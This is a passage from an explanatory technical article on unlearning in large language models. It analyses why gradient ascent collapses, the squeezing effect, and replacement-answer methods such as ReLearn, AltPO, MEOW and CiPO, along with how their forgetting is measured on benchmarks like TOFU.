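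For gradient ascent, $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the forget-set loss with its sign reversed, so the G-effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of that loss's gradient. A value of $-3.5 \times 10^5$ corresponds to a length of about 590. For the G-effect on the retain set to be as large, the gradient of the retain loss must be at least as long. A model that predicts retained text well has a short gradient on it, so by the time the measure peaks, the model has probably already lost much of that ability, and the peak partly reflects this earlier damage.

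The settings that Wang and colleagues list for their benchmark runs cap the gradient's length at 1, so the training code would shrink a gradient of length 590 almost 600-fold before the optimiser used it. The training steps were therefore not proportional to the original gradient lengths.

The cap limits the size of each step but doesn't change each token's share of it, so it does not correct the excess weight on already forgotten tokens that they blame for collapse. Much of each step can still go towards lowering probabilities that are already negligible, which may harm predictions on other text while adding almost no further forgetting.

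Wang and colleagues also split the G-effect by layer. It was much larger in the first third of the network than in the middle or last third, and negligible in the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. They conclude that gradient ascent distorts the general knowledge in the shallow layers most. But the G-effect measures only gradients, which pass back through all the later layers before reaching the shallow ones. Gradient growth in the later layers could also explain the pattern, wherever the knowledge is stored.

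Unlike the other later layers, the output layer also had a large G-effect, which did not return to near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps scaling up the logits because the objective has no minimum. Garg and colleagues' theorem predicts something close to this for bounded activations. Under NPO, the output layer's G-effect was negligible.

Weighted gradient ascent tests this explanation because it removes only the push on tokens the model has already forgotten. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on extraction strength, which measures how much of a memorised text a model can still reproduce. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10 per cent of the authors, its scores before unlearning were 0.83 on both the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent reduced both to zero. The weighted version reduced the forget-set score to 0.03 but left the retain-set score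 at 0.66. It achieved nearly all the forgetting without most of the damage, so the damage must come largely from continuing to push after the model has forgotten.

That result fits the drift explanation equally well. The weighting changes the proportions within a batch and also nearly stops the drift, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues report that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm if its extent is well controlled, which suggests that the total amount of ascent matters a great deal. They also note that the G-effect omits most information about the loss's curvature and relies on likelihood, which may be a poor guide to what a model knows.

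### Where the lost probability goes

Unlike the previous two explanations, the squeezing effect predicts which words will replace the forgotten answer. The effect occurs because gradient ascent raises the logit of each remaining token in proportion to that token's probability. Li and colleagues borrowed the term from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who studied how fine-tuning changes a model's predictions.

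Suppose that a model chooses between four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and that the first is the one to forget. Ten ascent steps with a step size of 1 change the probabilities as follows:

| Ascent steps | Target | Runner-up | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.181 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
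| 6 | 0.608 | 0.350 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.209 | 0.752 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.981 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The runner-up receives almost all the probability that the target loses. The other two tokens gain a little at first but end up with about half of their starting probability. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio $p_v/p_w$ between the probabilities of any two remaining tokens changes by $\eta(p_v - p_w)$, so the runner-up's advantage keeps growing. It starts about five times as likely as the third token and finishes about 126 times as likely.

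After ten steps of gradient ascent, the model assigns its new answer a higher probability than it ever assigned the old one. A retrained model would more likely spread probability over several plausible answers. NPO moves the model through nearly the same distributions, but more slowly.

Whether this counts as forgetting depends on the model's next most likely answer. If the fact is a street number, that answer may be a different number, and the secret is gone. But when a model has learned a fact well, the next most likely answer is often the same fact in other words. Li and colleagues call this result spurious unlearning and illustrate it with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that was trained to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

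When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, one version of the model, unlearned with NPO, replied, "She mainly writes in English." The original reply was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, so by both metrics the model appeared to have forgotten. The example is weak evidence that the knowledge remained, though, because English is an obvious guess, and a model that had never read about this author might well give the same answer.

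Gradient ascent failed differently. When Li and colleagues asked for the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the model repeated "always" over and over. Its scores for probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting on these metrics. Llama 3.1 8B also repeated "always" in reply to questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, real authors and world facts.

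The squeezing effect alone doesn't account for this, because "always" is not a likely second choice for a question about somebody's parents, let alone for all those questions. Li and colleagues accept this and attribute the collapse to the excess weight on forgotten tokens that Wang and colleagues describe. That weight explains why gradient ascent keeps making large updates, but not why the same word becomes the top prediction for every question.

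The shared output layer may partly explain this. Each update lowers the weight vectors of the tokens in the forget-set answers and raises those of the others. If the activations for different questions point partly in the same direction, tokens that occur often in the answers become less likely on every question. A word that seldom occurs there could then become the most likely prediction for all of them, and squeezing would increase its lead. The examples don't test this conjecture.

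### The measured probabilities

A single reply may be unrepresentative, so Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many answers. They collected varied answers to the forget-set questions from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20, middle 40 and bottom 40 per cent. A language model judged the most probable group to be the closest in meaning to the original answers.

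The NPO model's answers were only slightly less similar to the original answers than the top group was, and more similar than the middle group. They were also considerably closer to the original answers than the retrained model's were. Because the retrained model could make the same lucky guesses, this last comparison suggests that NPO left part of the knowledge in place.

The researchers also tracked the probability of each group during training. Under both methods, the most probable alternatives gained at first while the target answers lost, as in the four-token example. The alternatives kept their gains with NPO but later lost them with gradient ascent, and the model broke down. Xu and colleagues call a similar sequence the probability seesaw effect.

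The later part of this sequence doesn't match the four-token example, in which the runner-up never gives up its lead. The example treats each logit as a free number, while in a real model the logits depend on shared weights. Ren and Sutherland's formula, which Li and colleagues adopt, includes this dependence. After one training step on a forget-set answer $a$, the log-probability of another answer $a'$ to the same question changes by approximately

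$$\Delta \ln \pi(a' \mid q) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities add up to one. The four-token example contains only these two terms. The remaining term, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how much a weight change made for one text carries over to another, much as the dot product $x_i \cdot x'$ does in the linear classifier. "She mainly writes in English" shares several words with the answer to be forgotten, so training against that answer can also lower the probability of this sentence. Squeezing raises the probability of a paraphrase and shared weights can lower it, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

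The formula is accurate only for small steps, and it relies on $\mathcal{K}$ staying roughly constant during training. That assumption is reasonable early on and least reliable during a collapse, when the weights have moved far from where they started. The evidence for squeezing is therefore strongest for the first phase of gradient ascent and for NPO, which tends to remain in that phase.

### Suppressing the model's own answers

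If probability moves to other answers that the model already rates as likely, an unlearning method could lower the probability of those answers too. Li and colleagues call this bootstrapping, because the method uses the model's own predictions as extra targets for unlearning. They built one version for single tokens (BS-T) and another for whole answers (BS-S).

Gradient ascent aims its whole push at one token, $y$. BS-T spreads the push over a mixture:

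$$t = (1-\lambda)\, e_y + \lambda\, q$$

The vector $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. The distribution $q$ contains the model's $k$ most likely tokens, with their current probabilities scaled up to add to one, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the push goes to them. A step of size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,(p_v - t_v)$. If the $k$ tokens together have a probability of $Q$, then for any of them except the target this equals

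$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{Q}\right)$$

Under gradient ascent the change would be $\eta\, p_v$. BS-T therefore slows the runner-up's rise, but it lowers the runner-up's logit only if $\lambda$ exceeds $Q$. Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and of $k$ from 5 to 50. A model that knows an answer usually has almost all its probability in its top few tokens, so $Q$ is close to 1. Every change, including the one to the target, is then $1-\lambda$ times what gradient ascent would produce.

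BS-T changes little in the four-token example. With $k=2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first step lowers the target's logit by 0.059 instead of 0.100 and still raises the runner-up's, by 0.039 instead of 0.080. BS-T pushes the alternatives down only when the model is unsure, with its probability spread over many tokens. For confident predictions, its effect is closer to that of a smaller step size than to suppressing the whole neighbourhood of the target, which is how Li and colleagues present the method.

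BS-S addresses the problem more directly. For each question in the forget set, it samples one to five answers from the model and adds them to the set. If the model outputs "She mainly writes in English", that sentence becomes a target for forgetting. In the version that Li and colleagues implemented, the model produces new samples during training, so new paraphrases can become targets too. They acknowledge that their theoretical analysis covers only a version with fixed samples.

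A model that has lost the fact will still produce guesses. BS-S lowers the probability of those guesses too, which is a risk because a model retrained without the fact would produce similar ones.

Li and colleagues report that the probabilities of the target answers and the likely alternatives both fell steadily under BS-T and BS-S, without the early rise they had seen under gradient ascent and NPO. A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the resulting answers as more natural and less similar to the originals than those from the other methods. The squeezing explanation predicts these findings. For BS-T, however, the fall must come partly from something other than the token-level formula, such as positions where the model was unsure or the effects of shared weights.

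The benchmark scores give less support. On TOFU, the researchers combined a memorisation score, which is higher when less of the knowledge remains, with a utility score that includes fluency. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights:

| Share of authors to forget | NPO (1B, 3B, 8B) | BS-S (1B, 3B, 8B) | Retrained model (1B, 3B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
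| 10 per cent | 0.58, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.65, 0.65 |
| 5 per cent | 0.54, 0.57, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.61, 0.62 |
| 1 per cent | 0.53, 0.45, 0.44 | 0.57, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 |

BS-S beats NPO in every column, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 at 10 per cent, the setting in which Li and colleagues demonstrated squeezing. NPO already matched the retrained model on memorisation alone in that setting, at all three sizes, even though the memorisation score includes the probability of paraphrased answers. Either NPO leaves less knowledge behind than the judge's ratings suggest, or the score doesn't capture knowledge that the judge detects. Li and colleagues take the second view, so their case that BS-S forgets more thoroughly depends mainly on the judge's ratings.

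On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, NPO brought Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, close to guessing, with 27 per cent on biology and 30 per cent on cybersecurity. BS-S scored slightly lower, at 26 and 27 per cent. Its main benefit was that the model kept more of its general academic knowledge, as measured by MMLU, where the original model scored 58 per cent, the NPO version 44 and the BS-S version 54. Squeezing concerns what a model still reveals about the forgotten material, so it doesn't directly predict this gain, which gentler training would be enough to produce.

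## How training on replacement answers works

Training on replacement answers makes the old answer less likely by making a new one more likely. It uses ordinary gradient descent, so the updates shrink as the model learns the new answer.

### The push towards a new answer

Let $r$ be the token that should replace the old answer. The loss is $-\ln p_r$, and a descent step applied directly to the logits changes them by

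$$\Delta z_r = +\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq r)$$

Each training step raises the replacement token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The old answer usually starts with most of the probability, so its logit receives most of the total decrease, even though the old answer does not appear in the loss.

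In the earlier four-token example, suppose that the third token is the replacement. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Descent steps | Old answer | Runner-up | Replacement | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.186 | 0.295 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.102 | 0.711 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.838 | 0.008 |
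| 10 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.915 | 0.005 |

The first step raises the replacement's logit by 0.985, and the eleventh would raise it by only 0.085. Under gradient ascent, the eleventh step would still lower the old answer's logit by 0.99. The replacement loss also cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent objective has no minimum. Training on the replacement never stops updating the model, but each halving of the probability not yet assigned to the replacement takes about twice as many steps as the previous halving.

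The runner-up's probability more than doubles in the first two steps, then declines. If the runner-up is a paraphrase of the old answer, stopping training too early could leave the paraphrase more likely than it was at the start.

The old answer also stays more likely than the runner-up. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $v$ and $w$, neither of them the replacement, changes by $-\eta(p_v - p_w)$. This evens out their probabilities, whereas gradient ascent exaggerates the differences. Over ten steps, the old answer goes from about 11 times as likely as the runner-up to 1.4 times as likely. With free logits and a step size of at most 1, it can never fall behind, so it is still the model's second choice at the end, and somebody who samples enough replies will eventually see it.

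Some methods train on several replacements for the same question. If token $v$ is the target in a share $t_v$ of the examples, the average step is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(t_v - p_v)$$

With five equally common replacement answers, the updates shrink to zero when the model gives each one a probability of 0.2. The model then varies its answers instead of repeating one false answer with near certainty.

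When the new answer is a whole sentence, the loss covers every token in it, and the model predicts each one from the new answer's earlier tokens. Training therefore reinforces ordinary words such as "the" and "in", which gradient ascent makes less likely. But it directly lowers the old answer's probability only at the first token where the two answers differ. The old answer's later tokens follow a sequence that isn't in the training text, so training can change their probabilities only indirectly, through the shared weights.

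### Choosing the replacement

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, 2023) introduced an early method that replaces individual words to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. According to *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 picks out "anchor" words that tie a passage to the books and proposes substitutes. The method also uses the scores of a second model, trained further on the novels, because words that this model scores unusually highly are probably specific to them. The model that is meant to forget the novels then trains on the replacements with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In effect, it learns to continue a passage about Hogwarts as it would continue a story about any other school.

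In 2024, Yijiang River Dong and colleagues simplified the choice of which words to replace by treating every noun as an anchor. They drew substitutes from the model's next-token probabilities, excluding the most likely token.

Methods that work with questions can replace the whole answer, and the simplest replacement is a refusal. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, write refusal training as minimising $-\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid q)$, where $r$ is now a whole reply such as "I cannot provide information on that". The model learns to give a stock reply to a type of question. Because the refusals share their opening words, the updates for different questions raise the probability of the same few tokens, so refusal can easily spread to questions the model should still answer.

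Mekala and colleagues add that a stock refusal is very different from what the model would otherwise have written, so learning it takes larger changes to the weights. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) warn in *CiPO* that consistent refusals about one person also let an outsider infer which data the model has unlearned.

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call refusals, blank replies and gibberish "hard unlearning", and wrong but understandable answers "soft unlearning". They aim for soft unlearning because they expect hard unlearning to make a general-purpose model much worse to use. That is plausible for gibberish, but a user may well prefer a refusal to a confident but wrong answer.

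Training on vague replies teaches the model to stay on topic while leaving out names, numbers and places, without having to learn to refuse or say anything false. But a model retrained without the data would not normally answer this way either, and the evasive style may be as recognisable as a refusal.

A counterfactual answer keeps the usual form of a reply but replaces the true fact with a false one. Some methods train the model on question-answer pairs, while others use whole passages, such as an invented biography. In both cases, the model learns to state a particular falsehood fluently. Ye and colleagues found that counterfactuals written separately often contradict one another.

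MEOW deliberately trains the model on several conflicting answers. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with the invented fact "The kitty likes to memo", for which a separate language model writes "inverted facts" saying that the kitty likes to meow, to fish or to dance. Drawing on the idea that too much information impairs decisions, Gu and colleagues expect a model trained on several incompatible versions to forget the original fact. The token-level formula gives a simpler reason to expect uncertainty, since three equally common targets would each end up with about a third of the probability.

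MEOW then selects among the inverted facts using a score called MEMO. To compute it, MEOW cuts an answer short at successive points, has the model complete it each time, and measures how many words the completion shares with the actual ending. The average over these cuts shows how readily the model would produce that answer. MEOW keeps the inverted facts with either the highest or the lowest scores and trains the model on them with cross-entropy, without a retain set.

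### ReLearn from start to finish

ReLearn, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains on vague replies. Most of the work goes into writing the data. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes four kinds of variation on each question in the forget set:

- A simple variant rewords the question, so that the model does not tie the new answer to one phrasing.
- A contextual variant adds a setting or some details.
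- A noise variant adds spelling mistakes or informal language.
- A logical variant approaches the same fact from another angle, for example by asking for the parts of an email address instead of the address.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the original question is about the email address of an invented person, Isabella Marquez. The original answer is that she "can be contacted via email at isabella.marquez@futuramail.es". The simple variant of the question is "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?", and the noise variant is "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?"

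DeepSeek-V3 then writes a new answer to each variant. The answer must omit the original private content, be relevant to the question and introduce no new risks. The prompt specifies a professional tone and deliberate ambiguity. For the simple variant, the new answer directs the reader to an electronic messaging system with "a standard address format associated with her name".

This answer contains no address, but it hints at one, since the part before the @ sign really is her name. The contextual variant mentions her account at "XYZ Corporation", an employer that doesn't appear in the original pair, so a question meant to broaden the forgetting can introduce a new false claim about her.

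A language model then checks each new answer for private information. It reasons step by step before giving a yes or no, and any answer that fails is rewritten. Under the prompt's rules, parents' names, email addresses and home addresses are private, but names, occupations, birth dates and awards are public. These rules suit KnowUnDo, which separates private from public facts in a similar way. On TOFU, where birth dates and awards are among the facts to forget, a replacement answer could repeat them and still pass this check.

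ReLearn also turns the new answers into sentence completions, so that the model learns to be vague when completing text as well as when answering questions. In Xu and colleagues' example, the prompt is "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" and the target is "conventional electronic communication channels". The additional pairs also make the data more varied in length. The original KnowUnDo answers mostly have 10 to 20 words, while the new ones range from about 5 to 50.

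The last part of the training data is generic, based on questions from the WikiQA collection and a set of chatbot instructions. Xu and colleagues mix it with the new forget data in equal amounts. Halving the generic share lowered the ROUGE-L score on retained questions from 0.68 to 0.61, and raising the share by a fifth made almost no difference.

With $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_f$ as the new forget data, $\mathcal{D}_g$ as the generic data and $\mathcal{D}_r$ as the retain set, the loss has three parts:

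$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReLearn}} ={}& \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_f\cup\mathcal{D}_g}\left[-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]\\ &+ \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]\end{aligned}$$

The formula has three equally weighted parts, none of which can fall below zero. The first trains the model on the new answers and the generic ones. The second keeps its answers on the retain set correct, and the third keeps its whole distribution on that set close to the original. The old answers do not appear in the formula.

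In the Marquez example, the old and new answers both begin "Isabella Marquez can be", then the old one continues with "contacted" and the new one with "reached". Training on the new answer raises the probability of "reached" and so lowers that of "contacted", which makes the entire old sentence less likely. But it never directly trains the model on what should follow "contacted via email at", the words that came just before the address in the old answer.

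A model trained on vague replacement answers may still reveal the original information when a prompt differs from those in training, depending on how far the training generalises. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the prompt "Sven Eriksson resides at" originally produced a street address in Stockholm. After ReLearn, the model described a notable location in a European city instead. This suggests that vagueness can carry over to such prompts, though a single example doesn't show how often.

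For KnowUnDo, writing the data took 1,149,855 input tokens and 310,353 output tokens, and cost about $0.42. Writing and training together took about 240 minutes. Llama-2-7B needed three passes through the data, compared with ten for the gradient ascent and NPO runs. By Xu and colleagues' own measures, the trained model forgot most of the private facts and still produced fluent text. They still list the cost of writing data as a limitation, because it grows with the forget set and gradient ascent has no such cost.

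### Preference pairs

ReLearn lowers the old answer only indirectly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, uses a pair of answers and pushes one up and the other down. For unlearning, the preferred answer is the replacement $a'$, and the rejected answer is the forget-set answer $a$. Let $r_{a'}$ and $r_a$ be their current probabilities divided by their original ones. With the scaling that Mekala and colleagues use, the loss is

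$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_a}{r_{a'}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\left(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid q) - \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a'\mid q)\right)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r_a^\beta}{r_a^\beta + r_{a'}^\beta}$$

Fixing $r_{a'}$ at 1 and dropping the term for the replacement gives NPO. In DPO, the brake depends on the gap between the two answers, so it takes effect sooner than in NPO. The gap widens when the replacement becomes more probable as well as when the old answer becomes less probable.

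When both answers are single tokens, the $p_v$ terms cancel, so a DPO step raises the replacement's logit by $\eta W$, lowers the old answer's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. In the four-token example, ten steps with $\beta = 0.1$ give the replacement a probability of 0.993, the runner-up 0.006 and the old answer 0.00009. DPO therefore makes the old answer the least likely of the four, whereas ordinary replacement training left it in second place. The correct token is no longer a likely guess, but a retrained model might well have ranked it higher.

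The loss depends only on the ratio $r_a/r_{a'}$, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the old answer's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to text that is neither answer. This may explain why DPO with refusals, which Mekala and colleagues call IdkPO, can still produce gibberish even though it trains the model on well-formed replies. When they asked one such model what Elvin Mammadov's father, a paramedic, did for a living, it replied "hh alloof. hopefully."

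Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) keeps the loss but replaces the refusals with counterfactual answers. The model generates these answers itself before unlearning, from a prompt containing the question, the true answer and an instruction to write another version with "some alternate plausible facts". Mekala and colleagues sampled five alternatives per question and added an ordinary retain loss. They trained for two passes instead of ten, so the extra answers did not increase the total amount of training.

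The father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa was a civil engineer, and her mother was unemployed. In the alternatives, her father is a florist, a chef (twice), a dentist and an audiologist. The alternatives varied less for another author, Rajeev Majumdar. Two of the five make his father a painter and his mother an author, and two others allude to the same professions, probably because the model was repeating what it had stored.

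Mekala and colleagues had a base Llama-2-7B write the alternatives, because a model that was not trained on the authors' details cannot leak them in this way. With 10 per cent of the authors to forget, forget quality was 0.71, compared with 0.74 when the model being unlearned wrote its own alternatives, so such leaks seem to have done little harm on average.

The number of alternatives mattered more. Forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative per question, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The probability the model assigned to its own replies fell steadily, from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten, as the formula for several replacements predicts. The retrained model's figure was 0.89, so a model trained on several invented answers assigns less probability to its replies than one that never learned the fact.

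### Whether the downward push is necessary

Mekala and colleagues tested each direction separately on the same task:

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives only, cross-entropy | $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.63 |
| Alternatives only, preference-style loss | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.61 |
| Alternatives up, old answer down, cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.61 |
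| NPO (old answer down) | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| AltPO (both directions) | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Training only on the alternatives barely changed forget quality. The four-token example suggests why. Training on a new answer makes it the most likely one, but the true answer can remain more likely than other false answers. TOFU's truth ratio compares the true answer with false answers that the model never trained on.

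Raising the probability of replacement answers mainly made the model's replies more coherent. Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether replies to forget-set questions were sensible and consistent with the question. With AltPO, 86 per cent of replies passed. NPO's rate was well below that, at 20 per cent in the main comparison and 52 per cent in the table of variants. Subtracting the old answer's cross-entropy from that of the alternatives gave 49 per cent, so training on a good replacement does not make up for lowering the old answer's probability without restraint.

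MEOW's results conflict with the finding that training on alternative answers alone doesn't work. In MEOW, Gu and colleagues also used only false answers and cross-entropy, but they report forget quality of 0.99, 0.87 and 0.63 for Llama-2-7B when it had to forget 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors. Utility fell from 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54, whereas it did not fall in Mekala and colleagues' cross-entropy run. Gu and colleagues may have trained the model harder, which would have affected both the forgotten authors and everything else more.

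The choice of false answers may also have improved MEOW's results. Gu and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report for the model that wrote their inverted facts, and GPT-4 also wrote the false answers in TOFU's truth ratio. Training on sentences in a similar style could make the test's false answers more probable even if the model has not forgotten the true ones. Neither experiment separates this effect from real forgetting.

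The retain set matters because a model that learns to invent facts about some people may start inventing them about others. Jin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on invented answers about the real people in RWKU, and the model lost much of its other knowledge. Mekala and colleagues attribute this loss to the lack of a retain term.

### Combining ascent with learned examples

Smoothed Gradient Ascent keeps the gradient ascent loss and adds other examples to each update. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, combine each forget-set example with $K-1$ "normal" ones. A smoothing rate $r$ sets the coefficients:

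$$\text{forget: } -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad \text{each normal example: } -\frac{r}{K}$$

A negative coefficient means ascent and a positive one means ordinary learning. At $r = 0$ the method is gradient ascent. With $K = 4$ and $r = -0.8$, the forget example has a coefficient of $-1.6$ and each normal example has $+0.2$. With $r = +0.8$, all four coefficients are negative, so the model would unlearn the normal examples as well. The paper's other equations do not use consistent signs, but this reading follows from its definition of the coefficients.

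The coefficients always add up to $-1$, so a more negative $r$ strengthens both the learning and the ascent, and the combined objective still has no minimum. The normal examples change the direction of each update, but they don't make the updates stop.

On TOFU, Pang and colleagues mostly looked for retain-set examples that resembled each forget-set example, and used replies such as "I don't know" when they found none close enough. This is closer to gradient difference with carefully chosen retain examples than to training on replacement answers. For Harry Potter and the news articles in MUSE, GPT-4o mini wrote harmless text similar to each forget-set example, which is nearer to forward learning.

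The TOFU results vary by model. When 1 per cent of the authors were to be forgotten, OPT-2.7B reached a forget quality of 0.40 with the best smoothing setting, compared with 0.05 under gradient ascent. For Llama-2-7B, the best setting and gradient ascent both scored 0.007, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Gradient ascent barely reduced Llama's utility on this small task (from 0.62 to 0.60), so the comparison can't show whether smoothing prevents collapse on larger tasks.

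### Replacing the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the trace can reveal a fact that the final answer omits. R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, includes three kinds of refusal training. AnswerIDK replaces only the final answer with "I don't know", DirectIDK replaces both the trace and the answer, and ReasonedIDK trains the model to write a coherent trace that ends without a conclusion.

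Li and colleagues compared these methods on 260 questions about real public figures, half to forget and half to retain. After AnswerIDK, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 5 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly, down from 80 per cent. But a language-model judge still gave its reasoning a leak score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 before unlearning. The model also began refusing other questions, and its accuracy on the retain set fell from 79 to 10 per cent.

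CiPO replaces both the reasoning trace and the answer with counterfactual ones. For example, one R-TOFU question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992, and the original answer is Wei-Jun Chen. The model first writes a false answer, Shun-Lin Kao. A second prompt presents this name as the true answer and asks for confident reasoning that leads to it. The resulting trace mentions Kao's books and includes a description of double-checking his date of birth, although no check took place. Training on this trace teaches the model the made-up check as well as the false name.

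The model first trains on these traces and answers with ordinary cross-entropy. This warm-up makes the counterfactuals likely enough for preference training to work. Then, in each round $t$, the current model answers the forget-set questions, and its own output $y_{t-1}$ becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is always the counterfactual $y^*$, which includes both trace and answer. The preference loss is

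$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^*|}\ln\pi_\theta(y^*\mid q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid q) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the lengths keeps longer traces from counting more just because of their length. The margin $\gamma$ sets how much higher the counterfactual should score. Unlike DPO, this loss does not compare the model with its original version, which still contains the fact to be forgotten. CiPO also keeps the cross-entropy loss on the counterfactuals and a retain loss throughout.

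With fresh samples, training can target leaks that appear only after earlier rounds. If the model once wrote "Wei-Jun Chen" and now describes the same author without naming him, that description becomes the next rejected answer. But as with BS-S, once the model has lost the fact, the rejected answers will include harmless guesses.

Li and colleagues found that the warm-up alone produced almost no forgetting, which agrees with Mekala and colleagues' result for training only on alternatives. Using fixed rejected answers instead of fresh samples also weakened the forgetting considerably.

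On the real-person questions, the full method reduced accuracy on the forget set from 80 to 32 per cent and the leak score from 0.79 to 0.44, while accuracy on the retain set rose slightly, to 81 per cent. The method balanced forgetting and retention much better than AnswerIDK did, but it fell well short of the complete removal claimed in the paper's abstract.

The comparisons on R-TOFU need more caution. NPO and all three refusal methods scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 23 to 24 per cent on MMLU, while CiPO stayed close to the original model on both. Li and colleagues had rejected a publicly released version of the starting model because it was already damaged, and that version scored almost the same, with zero on GSM8K and 24 per cent on MMLU. They report using their own undamaged version for every later experiment, but the similar scores still make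 it hard to be sure how much of the damage the unlearning methods caused.

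## Experiments that favour replacement answers

The main evidence that replacement answers do less damage than gradient ascent comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of their own method, ReLearn. They compared it with gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7b-chat and Google's smaller Gemma-2-2b-it, training every version with LoRA.

On TOFU, Llama had to forget 10 per cent of the invented authors, and the researchers tested it on 200 forget-set and 200 retain-set questions from the same data as the unlearning runs. For the privacy part of KnowUnDo, the models first learned a training set and a separate validation set, and the researchers tested them on the validation questions after unlearning. A good score on KnowUnDo therefore requires forgetting and retention to carry over to questions not used in unlearning.

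The eight baselines paired gradient ascent or NPO with either the ordinary retain loss or the KL penalty. Each of the four pairings ran with and without SURE, which updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set.

### How the researchers scored forgetting and language

The knowledge forgetting rate and the knowledge retention rate both start by comparing entities. DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote ReLearn's training data, lists the names, addresses, dates and other key terms in the reference answer and in the model's reply, leaving out any that appear in the question. The coverage $E_i$ is the share of the reference's entities that reply $i$ contains. A second model then judges whether the reply and the reference contradict each other. Over $n$ questions, the two rates are

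$$\mathrm{KFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\left[E_i < 0.3 \text{ or contradiction}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\left[E_i > 0.3 \text{ and no contradiction}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A reply of "at at at" contains no entities, so it counts as forgotten. Li and colleagues found the same flaw in ROUGE-L. The threshold also misses some leaks. If a reference has four entities and the reply reveals only the email address, coverage is 0.25 and the reply still counts as forgotten.

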